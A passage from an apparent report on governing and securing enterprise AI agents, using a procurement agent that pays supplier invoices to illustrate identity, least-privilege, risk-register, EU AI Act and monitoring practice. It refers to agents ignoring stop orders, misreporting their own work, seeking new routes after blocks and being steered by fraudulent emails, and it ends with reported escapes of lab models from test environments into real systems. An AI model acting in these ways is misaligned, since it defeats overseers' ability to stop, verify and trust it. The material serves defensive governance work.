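|---|---|---|
| AC-03 Access enforcement | Systems enforce the permissions that the organisation has approved | A check of every payment against the supplier's total for the day and the age of the bank account |
| AC-06 Least privilege | Users, and programs acting for them, get only the access their tasks require | A definition of the task as paying one approved order, with access that ends after the payment |
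| AC-06(07) Review of privileges | The organisation reviews permissions at an interval it chooses | An interval of one month, and an extra review after any change of model, tool or instructions |
| IA-05 Authenticator management | The organisation issues, protects and replaces passwords and keys | Credentials that expire within minutes or hours, and a search for forgotten keys that the agent could find |
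| IA-09 Service identification | Programs identify themselves before they communicate | A separate identity for each agent, linked to its owner and its entry in the agent register |
| AU-03 Content of audit records | Logs show what happened, when, where, with what result and under whose identity | The text the model received, the version of the rules, and the person who confirmed the bank account |
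| AU-10 Non-repudiation | The organisation can prove that a person or program performed an action | Signed evidence of who gave the agent its authority and for which payment |

Most of the original requirements still make sense for agents. AC-06, the least-privilege control, already applies to programs that act for users, so agents don't need a new principle. The difficult part is defining the agent's task, because the definition determines what access is justified. For example, defining the task as "process supplier invoices" rather than "pay this approved order" would justify access to the contract archive.

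The effectiveness of AC-06(07) can depend heavily on the review interval a company chooses. A company could formally meet the control with a review every three years, but the agent might get several new models and tools between reviews. Such a schedule would be little better than the single review in the Five Eyes procurement scenario.

The company should also consider IA-09 and AU-10, which are not in the moderate baseline. These controls are optional for many conventional systems, but without them the company may be unable to show which agent made a payment and who authorised it.

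For the fraudulent invoice, the additions to the log would also show investigators that no employee had confirmed the new bank account.

However, these controls mainly establish whether the agent has permission to pay, and an agent deceived by a fraudster still has that permission. SI-10, on checking input, can catch an account number with too few digits, but not a valid number that belongs to the wrong person. The company still needs its rule against paying unconfirmed accounts. AC-03 would require the payment system to enforce that rule, but the catalogue does not supply the rule, so the company has to think of it.

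### An identity separate from the user's

Employees often give an agent their own password because this is the quickest way to get it working. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that systems then cannot reliably distinguish the person's actions from the agent's. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, with a link to the person or system that operates it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and refusing access to any agent not in a trusted registry.

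A separate identity makes it possible to delegate authority without impersonation. The agent acts under its own name, with limited rights that a named person has given it. For the furniture supplier's genuine invoice of 3,200 dollars, this could work as follows:

1. When the agent starts, the machine it runs on proves which software it has loaded and receives a certificate for the agent that is valid for one hour. SPIFFE, a framework for giving identities to programs, supports this.
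2. The financial controller has already delegated the right to pay approved orders, up to 5,000 dollars per payment. The company's authorisation server stores this decision with her name and an end date.
3. The agent requests the payment. The gateway checks the agent's certificate and the company's rules, then asks the authorisation server for a token, a short piece of signed data that grants access. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0.
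4. The server issues a token for this payment only. It names the controller, the agent, the order, the bank account and the amount, and it expires after five minutes.
5. The server ties the token to a secret key that only the gateway holds. Someone who copied the token could not use it without the key.
6. The payment system checks the token, makes one payment and records the token's number in the log.

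The record then shows that the agent paid on the controller's authority. If the controller had lent the agent her password, the record would show that she paid, and she would have trouble proving otherwise.

NIST criticises long-lived keys because anyone who obtains one can use it, and because people often leave them in settings files and logs. A token valid for five minutes would almost certainly have expired before PocketOS's agent found it. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

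Short-lived credentials help less if an attacker controls the agent itself, because the agent can keep requesting new ones. The damage then depends on what the authorisation server and the gateway will approve, so each token should cover one payment and the daily cap should apply to the total across all tokens.

When one agent passes work to another, NIST recommends that authority shrink at each step. If the procurement agent asked a second agent to convert an amount into euros, the second agent would receive the amount but no authority to make payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and the system records each grant of authority in the chain.

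Employees can also bypass this arrangement by running an agent on their own computer under their own login. The agent then has all of the employee's access and is not on any central list. NIST suggests running such agents in a sandbox or similarly restricted environment. Agents can also ask users for more information during a task. NIST warns that this feature could be used to collect passwords, which would again make impersonation possible.

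### Which standards NIST builds on

Most of the technology for agent identity already exists. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a NIST project to apply established standards to agents, and the August post adds several newer ones:

| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
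| OAuth 2.0 | Grants limited access without sharing a password | Issue a token for one payment |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms a user's identity, building on OAuth | Confirm that the financial controller is the person delegating authority |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give programs identities they can prove | Distinguish the procurement agent from the refunds agent |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Remove the agent's accounts everywhere when the company retires it |
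| Next Generation Access Control | Expresses detailed access rules about users, data and their characteristics | Show the agent only the order that matches an invoice |
| Model Context Protocol | Connects agents to tools in a consistent way, using OAuth for authorisation | Connect the agent to the vendor database |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Add details such as an amount to an OAuth request | Limit a token to 3,200 dollars and one account |
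| DPoP | Ties a token to a secret key | Make a stolen token useless without the key |
| Transaction Tokens (in development) | Carry the limits on a task from one service or agent to the next | Keep the currency agent from making payments |

The project covers agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can control both the agents and the systems they access. For now, it leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help the company manage its own procurement agent but not decide how far to trust a supplier's agent that writes to it.

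Booth and colleagues also raise two unresolved questions about access within a company. One is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. The other is what to do when a user is allowed to see several pieces of data separately but perhaps not the answer an agent produces by combining them. Both depend on what the organisation wants to allow, so no token format can settle them.

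*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST plans to produce a practice guide based on working examples from its laboratory. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed the August post in October 2026. A white paper edited by South (2025) finds that resources exist for securing today's agents, but treats delegated authority and access control at large scale as long-term problems.

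### What zero trust, the Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001 add

Zero trust is a security approach in which an organisation does not automatically approve a request just because it comes from inside its own network. NIST described an architecture for it in 2020. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to apply zero trust principles to agents and to check identity and permission for each request at a central policy decision point. The procurement agent already uses this gateway design.

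In the Five Eyes procurement scenario, zero trust would have required a separate approval for each request from the agents that relied on the procurement agent. But zero trust mainly verifies who is making a request and whether they have permission, so a genuine agent misled by a false email passes both checks. Zero trust can also take years to implement. NIST notes that granting access only when it is needed is still far from universal, even as more organisations adopt zero trust.

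The Cybersecurity Framework, also from NIST, helps an organisation see which parts of its security are missing. Version 2.0 groups the desired results under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Nearly all of the company's eight requirements for the procurement agent would fall under "protect". The 24-hour hold gives finance staff time to respond to a wrong payment, but none of the requirements would alert them to one.

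In December 2025, NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts the framework to AI. The draft was open for comment until January 30, 2026, as the National Law Review reported, and NIST planned to use the responses in a fuller public draft. A profile helps a company set priorities, but it describes results without specifying methods. It can include managing an agent's permissions as a goal, but the company still has to work out that its daily cap must count payments from separate tasks. For that level of detail, the company needs something like SP 800-53, and even then it has to write the payment rules itself.

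ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security across an organisation. A company that follows it decides which parts of its business to cover, assesses the risks, assigns an owner to each one, selects controls and justifies its choices. It must also audit itself regularly, and an outside auditor can certify that it meets the standard. The company can apply the same process to agents. For example, giving an agent access to the payment system is a significant change, so the company would have to reassess its risks.

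An ISO certificate gives a buyer less information about any particular agent. The vendor chooses what the certificate covers, so it could have one for its data centre but not for the product that runs the procurement agent. The auditor checks that the vendor manages its risks systematically, but this doesn't test whether a payment to an unconfirmed account would go through. A company buying an agent should therefore ask which services the certificate covers and which controls the vendor has chosen, and still run its own tests.

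### Finding failures between components

Security frameworks mostly list controls one at a time, but a system can fail even when each control works. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that risks in agent systems often come from interactions between models, people, tools and data. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, and its security version, STPA-Sec. STPA treats an accident as a problem of control, which may occur even though no part has broken. It has four steps, and the company could apply them to its rule on confirming bank accounts:

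1. Define the loss to prevent and the conditions that could cause it. Here the loss is money sent to a fraudster, and the dangerous condition is that the payment system treats a fraudster's account as confirmed.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each decision relies on. An employee phones the supplier and then confirms the account, which allows the payment system to pay it. The employee takes the phone number from the vendor record, which the agent maintains.
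3. Consider how each control action could be dangerous.
4. Look for the causes and write requirements that remove them.

The third step uses four standard questions. For the employee's confirmation, the answers might be:

| Question | Dangerous case |
|---|---|
| What if it does not happen? | A supplier really has changed banks, but nobody confirms the new account, and payments are late |
| What if it happens when it should not? | The employee confirms a fraudster's account |
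| What if it happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The employee confirms the account, and the agent changes the number before the payment |
| What if it ends too soon or lasts too long? | The confirmation remains valid years after the supplier has closed the account |

The diagram shows why even a careful employee might confirm a fraudster's account. The agent can edit vendor records, including phone numbers. If it has saved a false number from an email, the employee will call the fraudster to check the account. The agent stays within its permissions, the employee follows the procedure, and the payment system pays only a confirmed account. The company's test would still pass, because it checks only that the system refuses unconfirmed accounts.

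The analysis leads to three new requirements. The agent must not be able to change the phone numbers that employees use for confirmation. Each confirmation should apply to one exact account number, so that any later change cancels it. It should also expire if the company has not paid the account for a year. Engineers can test all of these without involving the model.

STPA may miss a problem if the people who draw the diagram forget something the agent can do, such as edit phone numbers. It also does not estimate how likely each failure is, so the company needs another way to set priorities. Agents add a further difficulty because analysts cannot fully describe how a language model turns information into actions. They have to assume that it might request anything its tools allow, which makes the list of possible failures long.

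The agencies offer no evidence on how well STPA works for agents. A thorough analysis can also take a team days or weeks, which would be excessive for an agent that only summarises documents. The effort is easier to justify for the procurement agent, which makes payments and maintains some of the records employees use to check it.

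## How are AI and enterprise risk frameworks extended to agents?

Even with good security controls, the company has to decide whether the procurement agent is worth the remaining risk. It also has to consider harm to outsiders, such as a self-employed supplier whose invoices the agent keeps rejecting, and compare the agent's risks with non-AI risks, such as a warehouse fire. AI risk frameworks help with the first two tasks. Enterprise risk management, which brings all of a company's risks together for its executives and board, helps with the comparison. Most AI frameworks are voluntary, but banks and companies that operate in the EU also have to follow rules that affect their agents.

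### NIST's four functions

The best-known framework is NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), short for AI Risk Management Framework. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibility and decide how much risk is acceptable.
- Map: describe what the system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm, then decide whether to go ahead.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks over time.
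- Manage: decide which risks to treat first, treat them, and prepare for incidents.

NIST wrote the framework for AI systems in general. In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile (Madkour, Newman et al.), which adapts its four functions to agents. The profile argues that existing frameworks concentrate on the model, while many of an agent's risks come from its tools, its surroundings and other agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) summarises the profile in detail.

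For the govern function, the profile grades autonomy from L0, where a person controls everything directly, to L5, where users only observe. Agents at L4 and L5 need extra safeguards, including full activity logs and role-based permissions. The procurement agent's actions fall into several autonomy tiers, so a single grade would describe it badly.

The profile also assigns responsibilities to each party. Model developers build in defences, vendors assess their products and disclose the risks, buyers put safeguards for agents into their contracts, and users give clear objectives and review requests for approval. Buyers should also require vendors to disclose how autonomous a product is. This disclosure matters most before the buyer signs, when it can still choose another vendor.

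According to the profile, an agent's abilities can be more dangerous together than separately, and an agent that is safe alone may cause harm alongside others. The company should therefore map the procurement agent together with the refunds agent that copies its account numbers.

The profile also covers discrimination, which a security review would probably miss. If the agent handles standard invoices well but sends unusual ones back, small suppliers without accounting software might regularly be paid late, even though no control has failed. Speeki's *Mapping your AI risk landscape*, a compliance firm's blog post, warns that companies often produce a risk map to satisfy a policy, then file it away until something goes wrong. An agent's risk map can be out of date as soon as the agent gets a new tool.

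For the measure function, the profile recommends comparing agents with people doing similar work, with their own past performance, and with single agents doing parts of the same task. It also recommends testing them under bad conditions, such as tight deadlines or a partial system failure. The comparison with people is useful because employees make wrong payments too, but when errors are rare, detecting a small difference takes a lot of data. If employees got 4 payments in 1,000 wrong and the agent got 3 wrong, the company would need roughly 55,000 payments from each to detect the difference reliably. At 1,000 payments a month, the agent would need more than four years, and its vendor would have replaced the model many times by then. The company would detect a large drop in performance much sooner.

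The profile adds the most to the manage function. Software monitors routine actions, people review unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee handles the most critical. "Guardian" agents may monitor other agents when the stakes are low. If people can't see an agent's reasoning well enough, the profile recommends treating the agent as untrusted and limiting it from outside, as a hard control does.

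Some of these recommendations need adapting. For example, the profile calls for human approval and validation of any communication outside the organisation. Applied literally, this would require an employee to approve about 1,000 payment confirmations a month, most of them identical except for the amount. A fixed template that software fills in from the payment record would prevent nearly all of the possible harm without taking up the employee's attention. The profile acknowledges that managing agents takes more resources than managing other general-purpose AI, and that many ways of measuring the risks are still immature.

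### Do the profile's checks come too late?

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents but argues that its controls rest on the same model-centred assumptions that the profile itself criticises. For example, the profile uses checkpoints, where a person steps in after an agent has worked unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of calls to other software, but the agent may already have made the decisions that matter by then.

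The procurement agent, for example, needs about four tool calls per payment, so a checkpoint after every 50 calls would let around 12 payments through before anyone reviewed them. The article instead recommends requiring approval before a sensitive action. It also recommends comparing each proposed action with an approved list, rather than defining an agent's scope once at deployment, because agents choose tools and delegate work as they go.

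Both suggestions are sensible, and the gateway already does much of this. But the criticism is too broad because, according to PPC Land, the profile also recommends checking plans before an agent carries them out and requiring human review of high-risk actions. The article is also wrong that agents do not work in discrete steps where a checkpoint would fit, at least for agents whose tool calls pass through a gateway, since the gateway can hold each call. The article ends by promoting its author's catalogue of 48 controls, which may explain why it emphasises the gaps.

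### NIST's draft successor

On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. It succeeds the 2023 framework, and "SI" is the US government's new term for AI. The announcement's graphic shows the same four functions as the 2023 framework, so a company that has organised its work around them probably won't have to start again. Rewriting internal policies to match the draft would be premature because it may change.

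The successor may cover fewer kinds of harm. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The Berkeley profile builds on version 1.0 and contains guidance on misinformation and discrimination. A company that cares about late payments to small suppliers should put that risk in its own policy, so that the risk stays covered when the company adopts a new version of the framework.

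### Singapore's framework for deployers

Singapore has written a framework specifically for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January and sets out four dimensions:

- Assess and limit the risks in advance, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and data.
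- Make people meaningfully accountable, with defined points where a person must approve.
- Use technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as baseline tests and access only to approved services.
- Help end users act responsibly, through transparency and training.

The framework is voluntary. Its main practical advantage over NIST's is that it starts with the decisions a deployer faces. The company would first ask whether paying invoices is a suitable job for an agent, and then how to control the agent. The fourth dimension fits the procurement agent less well. The company can train its purchasing staff, but suppliers also deal with the agent every day and never agreed to use it. The company could at least tell suppliers that an agent reads their email and give them a person's phone number.

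IMDA treats its framework as a living document and published version 1.5 in May 2026, adding company case studies and more on multi-agent and third-party risk. A company that rents a procurement agent can face both risks at once. The vendor's product might send each supplier's tax number to another firm's agent for checking, without the company knowing that agent exists. IMDA advises asking vendors for logs of tool use, but these would reveal the arrangement only if they include what the product passes to others. The company should therefore ask for a list of outside agents and the data each one receives.

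### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A vendor may also offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. To meet the standard, the organisation must assess and treat its AI risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside body can then certify the management system, usually for three years with a check each year.

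Like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, this one covers the organisation, not a particular agent. The auditor checks the vendor's process for assessing AI risks, largely by interviewing staff and sampling records. The vendor can replace the model between audits and keep its certificate. The certificate also can't cover decisions the buyer makes, such as which access keys the agent gets.

A certificate is still useful, because a vendor with a process for reviewing changes is more likely to notice when a new model behaves worse. A buyer can learn more by asking for the product's own risk assessment and the records of its last model change. If a certified vendor can produce neither, the product may be outside the certificate's scope.

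Claims that a product "aligns with" a framework are weaker evidence. In July 2026, Microsoft published a comparison of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit with NIST's four functions. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) clearly labels the comparison an internal self-assessment, not a certification or an outside audit, and tells organisations to carry out their own. Some other vendors will probably be less clear about the status of their claims.

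### One entry in the risk register

Most large companies keep several risk registers, which list things that could go wrong in areas such as technology, finance and safety. These are separate from the agent register, which lists the company's agents. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-221, explains how technology risk registers feed into an enterprise risk profile, the overview that senior leaders use. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists super intelligence among the technology risks it covers, alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. Comments on the draft were due by December 7.

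The draft recommends describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. A rating such as "Prompt injection: high" does not help a board decide whether to fund a safer agent or a new sprinkler system. The following example entry for the procurement agent uses invented figures and assumes that the agent has reached the final stage of its plan and is allowed to make most payments on its own.

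| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent saves a false phone number from an email. An employee calls it and confirms a fraudster's bank account, and the agent pays a real supplier's invoices into that account for a month |
| Financial impact | 80,000 dollars: 54,000 in payments the company cannot recover, and 26,000 for the investigation and extra work |
| Mission impact | Employees process all invoices by hand for a week, and some payments are late |
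| Reputational impact | The unpaid supplier may stop deliveries and warn others |
| Likelihood | 10 percent a year |
| Expected loss | 8,000 dollars a year |
| Response | Stop the agent from changing phone numbers, and cancel a confirmation whenever the account number changes. Cost: 3,000 dollars a year |
| Remaining risk | 3 percent a year, or an expected loss of 2,400 dollars |
| Risk owner | Financial controller (by name) |
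| Next review | In six months, or after any change of model, tools or permissions |

The response reduces the expected loss by 5,600 dollars a year for 3,000 dollars, so it seems worthwhile. But the likelihood is a guess, because companies have published so little about fraud through agents. If the controls remove 70 percent of the risk whatever the original likelihood, they pay for themselves when that likelihood is above about 5 percent a year. The financial controller therefore only needs to judge whether it is probably higher than that. She might also choose the controls at a lower likelihood, because losing a supplier could cost more than the loss estimated in the entry.

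The board of a large company would hardly notice an expected loss of 8,000 dollars. The enterprise view matters because many small entries can have the same cause. Telukunta and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model may fail together. Suppose the company has 40 agents, each with a 10 percent chance a year of causing an 80,000-dollar loss. The expected total is 320,000 dollars a year whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the company would lose 800,000 dollars or more only about once in 200 years. If a flaw in the shared model makes all 40 agents fail together, the company has a 10 percent chance each year of losing 3.2 million dollars.

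The truth would be somewhere in between, and separate registers in 40 departments would not show it. Each entry should therefore name the model and the vendor, so the risk team can add up everything that depends on them. The board can then decide whether to pay for a second vendor or to keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand.

### Bank rules on models

Banks have managed the risks of mathematical models for much longer than most companies have used AI. SR 11-7, guidance that US supervisors issued in 2011, set the pattern for this work. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, and people independent of the developers check that each one, including those from outside vendors, is sound. The bank monitors the results and reviews every model at least once a year. Supervisors can use such guidance when they examine a bank, although it is not law in itself.

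It is less clear whether an agent is a "model". The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. This covers an agent that scores invoices for fraud risk, but not one that writes to suppliers. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority chose a wider definition in 2023 that also allows qualitative output. A bank should check its own supervisor's current position. Even if an agent falls outside the definition, requirements on outsourcing, fraud and operational failures may still apply.

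The inventory and the independent challenge carry over well to agents, but validation is harder. A credit model gives the same score for the same application, so a validator can test it on thousands of past loans. The procurement agent's result depends on a sequence of emails, searches and tool calls, and past records do not show what would have happened if the agent had taken a different step. An annual review is also too slow if the vendor changes the model every few weeks. The bank could validate the gateway's rules in the usual way, since they are deterministic, and rerun a fixed set of test invoices whenever the model changes.

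### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but it defines AI systems broadly enough to include them. The strictest duties for permitted systems depend on their use. Listed high-risk uses include recruitment, credit checks on individuals and decisions about public benefits. AI can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product such as a machine. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. The National Law Review gives the same dates, but Telukunta and colleagues, writing in August, still give the old start date of August 2026.

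An agent that matches invoices and pays other companies is probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if the purchasing department asked it to choose between freelance designers, because the Act's high-risk list covers recruitment and access to self-employment. The company could then have a provider's duties as well as a user's. The Act places the provider's duties, which normally fall on the firm that developed the system, on anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. One sentence in a prompt may be enough to change an agent's purpose in this way, whereas conventional software would need a development project. The company should therefore prohibit the agent from evaluating individuals and give it no access to job applications, well before December 2027.

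The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, build in logging, design it for human oversight and assess it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned for the change and documented it in the first assessment. This is awkward for agents whose models and tools change often, so their providers have a reason to define in advance what may change, such as the model version, and what may not, such as the list of actions the agent can take.

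A company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The procurement agent's 18-month limit on logs would satisfy that minimum. Article 14 requires, among other things, that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. An approval button alone would be a poor way to comply, because few people in Anthropic's test refused a dangerous command. A company should test its reviewers with planted errors before relying on them to meet a legal duty.

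Providers must also design AI systems that deal directly with people, whether high-risk or not, so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The procurement agent's emails to suppliers should therefore identify it as an AI system.

### Extend the old frameworks or replace them?

A risk framework for agents has fairly broad support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security needs most. A risk management framework for agentic AI came tenth in importance but fourth in cost-effectiveness. Permission frameworks for agents, which are closer to hard controls, came third in importance.

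A high score for cost-effectiveness is consistent with the case for extending existing frameworks. Companies already have risk owners, registers and auditors, and adding agents to their work costs less than creating a separate system that executives would have to learn. But Gekker and colleagues also warn that traditional governance frameworks may no longer be enough, so their ranking should not be read as an endorsement of extension. Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the result. One co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, and others work for a firm that sells security assessments. They disclosed these interests, and independent reviewers took them into account when checking the paper.

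Telukunta and colleagues argue that extending existing frameworks will fail if nothing else is done. Approving a conventional automated program also approves its behaviour, but this isn't true of an agent, because its behaviour also depends on what it reads and remembers and which other agents it interacts with. Tests of single agents also reveal little about how groups behave. They cite experiments in which populations of 24 to 200 agents developed shared conventions and biases that no individual agent had.

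One proposal would apply control theory to single agents, the study of complex systems to groups, cybernetics to human oversight and reliability engineering to whole fleets. For fleets, it borrows the "error budget" from the engineers who run large websites, who accept a certain amount of downtime and become more cautious as they use it up. An agent's budget would cover bad decisions, and its autonomy would shrink as the budget ran out. For example, a company might accept three wrong payments a month. After the second, the limit for payments without approval would drop from 5,000 to 500 dollars, and after the third, an employee would have to approve every payment. The agent's autonomy would then depend on its recent work rather than on a test it passed months earlier. But the method depends on detecting errors promptly, and a company may discover a fraud only weeks later, when the real supplier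 complains.

For oversight, they use a principle from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. They turn this into a condition:

human variety × amplification ≥ the agent's behavioural variety at its peak

Amplification is anything that lets people handle more cases, such as software that groups similar ones. If the procurement agent produces 400 unusual cases in its busiest month and the reviewers can handle 80, the software would have to multiply their capacity by five, perhaps by letting one decision settle five similar cases. This calculation can show that a plan is unworkable before it causes harm, but it is less precise than it looks. There is no agreed way to count kinds of cases, so five invoices with odd amounts might count as one kind or five.

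Their objection is strongest against rules that depend on a check before release, such as the EU's assessment of high-risk systems or a bank's validation of a new model, although both also require monitoring afterwards. It is weaker against NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which treat risk management as continuous. However, these two describe responsibilities and processes and leave the actual limits to the company, so a company can follow them carefully and still have no software that blocks the third payment of 4,900 dollars.

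Neither side has shown that its approach reduces harm. Telukunta and colleagues found that most documented failures crossed several levels, but they did not show that companies using their framework have fewer failures. They also cite a maturity model based on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Better governance went with fewer incidents in that model, but the evidence comes from simulations. Many of their own proposals, such as escalation to a person and deliberate fault tests, are existing practices with a new theoretical explanation. The company can therefore keep its risk owners, registers and audits and add an error budget without first deciding which theory is right.

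## How is a deployed agent monitored, stopped and investigated?

Tightening an agent's limits after an error works only if someone notices the error. The gateway blocks actions that break a rule, but some harmful actions break no rule. A company therefore also needs records of what its agents do, alerts that reach the right person in time, and a way to stop an agent mid-task.

Few companies seem ready for AI incidents. Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that many have rehearsed their response to ransomware or stolen data, but not many have updated their plans to cover AI. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, made a similar point in an abstract that NIST (2026) published for a May 2026 workshop, though neither he nor Hengesbaugh gives figures.

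### What to record

Investigators need five kinds of record to reconstruct what an agent did:

| Record | Contents | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The full text the model received, including emails and stored notes | Whether an outsider's text steered the agent |
| Tool calls | Every request in order, and any other agent it started | How the agent reached the harmful action |
| Permissions used | The credential, the person whose authority it carried, and any recent change in access | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |
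| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what their screen showed | Whether the reviewer could have spotted the problem |
| Results | What the payment system or database did, according to its own records | Whether the agent's report was true |

The results should come from the other systems because an agent can misreport its own work, as in the live laboratory. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with system logs. They also warn that tools may operate outside what a company monitors. If the procurement agent uses another firm's currency converter, the company's logs may show the request and the answer but not what the converter did in between.

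Complete records quickly become too long to read. If the model receives 10,000 words at each step, mostly standing instructions and tool descriptions, and needs four steps per payment, a thousand payments a month produce 40 million words. Nearly all of them are repeated, and the one important detail might be a changed digit in an account number.

The company can store each repeated text once and have later log entries refer to it. This saves space and makes changes easier to see, because a new version of the instructions appears as a new text. Investigators also need each invoice to have the same reference number in every system. Otherwise they have to match entries in the gateway's log and the payment system's log by time, which is difficult when several agents work at once.

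### Alerts from rules and from normal behaviour

Some alerts follow a written rule, such as "a supplier's bank account has changed without an approval number". Others compare an agent with its own history. If the procurement agent normally makes 40 to 60 payments a day, 90 payments before lunch would stand out even if each was within the limits. Thirty searches for a single invoice would also stand out.

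Alerts for departures from an agent's usual behaviour can catch problems that nobody predicted. However, a new agent has no history to compare against, and a new model can trigger false alarms by changing the agent's behaviour in harmless ways. An attacker with a stolen key may also go unnoticed by acting much as the agent usually does.

A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of the agent's 4,000 monthly tool calls raises 40 false alarms a month. If it also catches one real problem that month, 40 of the 41 alerts are false, and the employee who checks them may soon stop looking carefully. To limit interruptions, an unusual number of searches can wait for a daily review, while a change of bank details without approval should alert someone immediately.

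The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest two further signals. One is a mismatch between an agent's stated plan and its actions, for example if the plan is to check a delivery date but the agent opens bank details. The other is a guardrail blocking the agent or a person refusing its request. Blocks and refusals deserve early review because the agent's next attempt may take a route that no rule covers.

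AI can help read the logs. Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests because of the amount of data involved (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). These monitors can miss things, as reviewer models do. A company can test any monitor by making an unapproved change in a test copy of its systems and timing how long the alert takes to reach a person.

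### Who can stop an agent, and how

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task.

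Comparing an agent to an insider is useful because companies already know how to suspend an employee's access without the employee's cooperation. They should be able to do the same with an agent, because it may ignore an order to stop, as Cursor's did. The agent may also have started other agents with their own credentials, so disabling one login may not be enough.

For the procurement agent, the security officer on duty and the financial controller can each order a stop without asking anyone. They should not need to be certain that something is wrong. An unnecessary one-hour stop delays about six payments, but waiting an hour to stop the agent in a real incident could put around 31,000 dollars at risk, or more if the agent is paying faster than usual. Saul (2026) recommends working out such trade-offs in advance, in a decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without halting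 its business and what it would cost to do nothing.

A stop has several parts:

1. The gateway refuses every new request from the agent. This takes effect first because the agent can't reach the payment system any other way.
2. The authorisation server issues no more tokens and cancels the valid ones. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they would still accept a cancelled token until it expires. The five-minute lifetime limits this gap. Engineers also replace any long-lived key the agent could have read.
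3. The same restrictions apply to every agent that the procurement agent started. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see these sub-agents, so the gateway should record which agent started each one and refuse any it can't trace.
4. Finance staff deal with half-finished work. They look for requests without a recorded result, hold the payments that have not gone out, and check whether the others arrived.

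Stopping an agent suddenly can itself cause problems. If the agent has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid, an employee who takes over might pay it again. The payment system should therefore recognise an invoice number it has already paid.

### Returning to a version that worked

After a stop, engineers can restore an earlier version of the agent that behaved well. This "known-good" version has to include the model, the standing instructions, the tools, the gateway's rules and the agent's memory. If engineers restore everything except the memory, a false note left there, such as one about a supplier, could cause the same error again. A company that rents its agent also depends on the vendor to keep the old model available, a commitment worth putting in the contract.

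Restoring the agent does not repair the data it changed. Kovrr, a company that sells risk software, argues in a blog post that reversing the agent's changes is the main task in recovery, since there is usually no malicious program to remove. Loading last night's backup of the vendor records would also erase everything employees entered today. It is safer to use the logs to find and reverse only the agent's changes, provided the logs contain both the old and the new values.

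### The October 2026 practices

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into the systems of real organisations. According to Johnson, many researchers at these companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. Cybersecurity experts told his publication that the test environments lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring.

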